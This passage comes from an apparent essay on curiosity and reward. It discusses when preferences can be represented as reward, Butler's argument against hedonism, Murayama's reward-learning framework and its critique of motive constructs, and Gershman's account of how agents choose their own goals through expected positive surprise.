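A taste for novelty can violate the fifth condition. Suppose a monkey values seeing picture A at 1 the first time and 0.7 the second time, and values seeing picture B for the first time at 0.9. At first it prefers A by 0.1. Once it has seen A, it prefers B by 0.2, and multiplying 0.1 by a factor between 0 and 1 can't reverse the preference. As in Alice's task, memory solves the problem, but seeing A for the second time has to count as a different observation from seeing it for the first time.

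A strict limit on danger can break independence. Suppose a mouse wants to learn as much as possible but accepts at most a 10% chance of attack. It prefers a visit that provides 1 bit of information with a 10% risk to one that provides 3 bits with a 20% risk, because the second is over its limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the mouse goes out. The first visit then provides 0.5 bits on average with a 5% risk, and the second provides 1.5 bits with a 10% risk. Both are now within the limit, so the mouse switches to the second, a reversal that no sum of rewards and penalties can produce.

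Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such limits don't fit their definition of a goal. One could instead conclude that some animals have goals that reward can't represent. They also consider the evidence that people often choose inconsistently, and reply that a person may pursue a consistent goal badly. That may be true, but the reward is then harder to find, because an observer has to decide which choices are mistakes.

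The theorem derives a reward from preferences. If a monkey's preferences meet the five conditions, we can assign a reward to new pictures that matches its choices. But we assign that reward because the monkey prefers the pictures, so the reward can't explain why it prefers them. To explain the preference, we need evidence of something in the monkey that produces it.

### Does a curious person want the answer or the satisfaction?

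The English clergyman Joseph Butler made a related argument about pleasure in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He opposed the view that people pursue everything for their own satisfaction, arguing that we get satisfaction from things because we want them. Revenge, for instance, satisfies only someone who wants it. A person who wanted nothing except satisfaction would have no way to get it.

The same problem appears if we write the view as a reward function. Suppose the reward for an outcome is the satisfaction of getting what we want, and we want only reward. The definition then becomes r = r, which is true of every number. A reward has to be for something else, such as food, a new picture or an answer.

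Someone reading the last chapter of a detective story enjoys finding out who the murderer is, but the sentence that names the murderer would give no pleasure to someone who didn't care. Her pleasure seems to depend on already wanting to know. If she wanted only the satisfied feeling, she should be happy to skip the chapter and take a pill that produced the same feeling without the answer, but many readers would presumably rather have the answer.

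A hedonist, who thinks people ultimately want only pleasure and relief from discomfort, could reply that the reader wants the answer because not knowing is uncomfortable, just as she might want a plaster because a cut hurts. Her wish comes before the pleasure, but that doesn't prove she wants the answer for its own sake. She may also refuse the pill because the idea of being fooled is unpleasant.

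Another reply is that some pleasures don't require an earlier desire. Someone can enjoy the smell of flowers without having wanted to smell them. A child might come across surprising facts by accident, enjoy them and only then start looking for more. In reinforcement learning too, the reward for a new picture comes first and then gives value to the pattern that leads to it.

Butler's argument therefore doesn't refute hedonism, but it does require hedonists to identify the pleasure or discomfort independently of the choice. They could say that players in the balloon game asked for disappointing answers to escape the discomfort of not knowing. To test this, they would need to measure the discomfort before each choice and check whether it predicts who asks.

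The argument is weaker against reward in the learning theorist's sense. A monkey can aim to get a new picture, and getting it can strengthen whatever the monkey just did, even if the monkey is aiming at neither the strengthening nor a feeling. Reward in this sense explains how the monkey came to want the picture, but it doesn't explain what the monkey wants.

### When does "curiosity is rewarding" explain something?

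The claim that curiosity is rewarding explains something only if researchers measure the reward independently. They have already tested what people and monkeys will risk or give up for information, and whether monkeys will learn a task to get a view.

An experimenter could combine these tests. Suppose a monkey will give up at most 0.2 millilitres of juice to see a new picture. The experimenter then tries to teach it two new actions, one that brings a new picture and one that brings 0.2 millilitres of juice. If novelty works like other rewards, the monkey should learn both at about the same speed. If it learns only the action that brings juice, the trade showed that the monkey has a preference for new pictures, but not that they are a reward in the learning theorist's sense.

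*A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition* (Murayama, 2022) offers one of the most developed versions of the claim. In this framework, a person notices a gap in their knowledge and estimates how rewarding the missing information would be. If the estimate is high enough, they look for the information. Finding it is rewarding, which makes them more likely to look for similar information later. What they learn also helps them notice further gaps.

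Food has no equivalent of this last step, because a meal doesn't usually make someone hungrier. Suppose each answer leads, on average, to m new questions that the person goes on to answer. If m is less than 1, a single question leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) answers in total, including its own. With m = 0.5, the person loses interest after about two answers, and with m = 0.9, after about ten. If m is above 1, the interest can sustain itself. The framework therefore connects brief curiosity about one fact with an interest that lasts for years.

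It is also more than a label, because it predicts that teaching people a little about a subject should make them less curious about the questions they can now answer, but more likely to look for further information on the subject, though only if they notice new gaps in their knowledge. Researchers would have to measure these gaps separately from curiosity. Otherwise they could explain any loss of interest by saying that gaps had closed, and any gain by saying that new ones had opened.

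Murayama's framework does not specify which information is rewarding. He suggests that several kinds of reward probably contribute to curiosity. Until someone specifies the mixture, his theory can fit almost any result, a weakness it shares with other theories that combine rewards.

### Is a motive only a name for what it explains?

*A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* (Murayama and Jach, 2025) criticizes psychologists for explaining complex behaviour by motives whose workings they don't describe. Its main example is the need for competence, which psychologists use to explain why monkeys solve puzzles and why people study a subject for years. Saying that people explore because they have a basic motivation to master their surroundings doesn't explain what that motivation is or how it produces exploration. If we explain that motivation by another motive, we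 have to explain that one too, and so on without end.

This differs from the objection that such explanations are circular, which Murayama and Jach don't consider the real problem. If we attribute a child's interest in puzzles to a need for competence, we can predict that the child will also seek difficult games. That prediction may be correct even if we don't know how the need works. So a motive can be more than a redescription of behaviour and still be a "black box".

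When a motive is poorly defined, it is also hard to establish what it causes. Suppose researchers want to know whether satisfying the need for competence improves exam results. They might compare students with the same self-esteem, to rule out its influence. But if self-esteem is part of the need for competence, this removes some of the effect they want to measure. They can't resolve this by collecting more data, because the definition of the motive doesn't specify what belongs to it.

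Murayama and Jach recommend describing the steps that produce the behaviour, and use Murayama's framework as an example. An agent built on that framework would keep expanding its knowledge as if it had a need for competence, although no part of it represents such a need. They suggest that the motive is a pattern people see in the agent's behaviour, not the cause of that behaviour.

They acknowledge that their framework still assumes that agents seek rewarding information, which is itself a kind of motive. It would be more specific to say that agents seek surprise or information gain, and more specific still to describe how a brain calculates either. At some level of detail, the word "motive" stops being useful. For example, when a sudden movement draws our eyes, saying that we were motivated to look adds little to a description of the reflex.

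Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, disputes the view that higher-level motives have no causal role, and argues that they are real and causally powerful. An analogy with temperature makes this plausible. The temperature of water depends on the motion of its molecules, but high temperature can still make an egg set. Similarly, curiosity could depend on many smaller processes and still cause a person to open a book. Other commentators point out that many theories of motivation already describe mechanisms.

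Temperature is useful for explaining other things because different ways of measuring it agree and changing it has regular effects. Curiosity would be useful in the same way if, for example, a person would pay more and wait longer for an answer when they rated themselves more curious about it. If these measures often disagreed, "curiosity" would be a convenient name for several processes, and representing it with a single reward would probably be misleading.

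### Where do goals come from?

Reinforcement learning usually begins with a reward that someone else has chosen, but people often set their own goals. A child may decide to cross a room without touching the red tiles, although nobody has offered a reward for it. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes a way for agents to choose such goals. After picking a goal, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, and learns to reach it by the usual methods.

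An agent that picked goals by their value would keep choosing the easiest one, so Gershman suggests that it chooses goals that will turn out better than it expects. It does this by adding up the discounted prediction errors it expects along the way. If the agent's estimates change slowly enough for us to treat them as fixed, most of the terms cancel, leaving

U = V − V̂

V is how well the agent would actually do, and V̂ is how well it currently thinks it would do. The table uses invented numbers to apply this to a child choosing a puzzle.

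| Puzzle | Actual value, V | Child's estimate, V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| New and manageable | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Far too hard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harder than it looks | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The child picks the new, manageable puzzle. Once she has learned what to expect from it, its U falls to 0 and she chooses another. Gershman also considers a mixture of U and ordinary value, which would let her return to a puzzle she knows she can do.

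It is hard to explain how the child could know that the puzzle's actual value is 0.6. If she knew, she would raise her estimate and the expected surprise would disappear. Gershman accepts that the agent has to anticipate which goals will bring positive surprises, so it needs some clue other than the actual value. For example, the child may have noticed that puzzles of this kind usually turn out easier than they look, but not yet have adjusted her estimate for this one.

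Gershman uses the same quantity to explain why people sometimes avoid information and pigeons seek it. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid testing. If they are too optimistic, they should expect the news to disappoint them. Pigeons that give up food for early signals may instead be too pessimistic about the food, so the signals are good surprises. He suggests that a long delay between signal and food makes the pigeons' estimates less accurate and keeps them closer to a low starting expectation. Without independent evidence of these estimates, a theorist could assume optimism or pessimism to suit each result. But the explanation also predicts that the pigeons' preference will be stronger when the delay is long, and Gershman cites evidence for this.

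Self-set goals can also change which effort seems worthwhile. In an experiment that Gershman describes, four- and five-year-olds entered a room where some pencils on the wall were within easy reach and others were so high that the children had to jump for them. Most of the children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but those invited to play did not show the same preference. Jumping makes sense if the child's goal was to make a game of it, but it would be wasted effort if getting a pencil were the only reward.

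An agent that chooses its own rewards could also cheat by deciding that everything is rewarding. Gershman's rule discourages this, because an agent that expects reward everywhere gets no positive surprises. Similarly, solitaire players could declare at any time that they have won, but such a win wouldn't be worth much to them.

Reward can still represent these self-set goals. Gershman points out that we can redescribe any agent of this kind as an ordinary reward maximizer by including its goal and internal condition in its state. He argues that it is still useful for the agent to choose a goal first, because it can then plan for that goal alone. Choosing a goal first also helps explain why people sometimes persist with a goal after a better one has become available.

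The account still has to explain why an agent prefers good surprises. Even if evolution favoured this preference, that would not show which goals a particular child will set. To test the account on children, an experimenter could ask them how well they expect to do at several games and how quickly they expect to improve. Suppose a child expects to improve quickly at one game and does, while at another she improves slowly but does better than she expected. She should choose the first game again if she values learning progress, and the second if she values good surprises.
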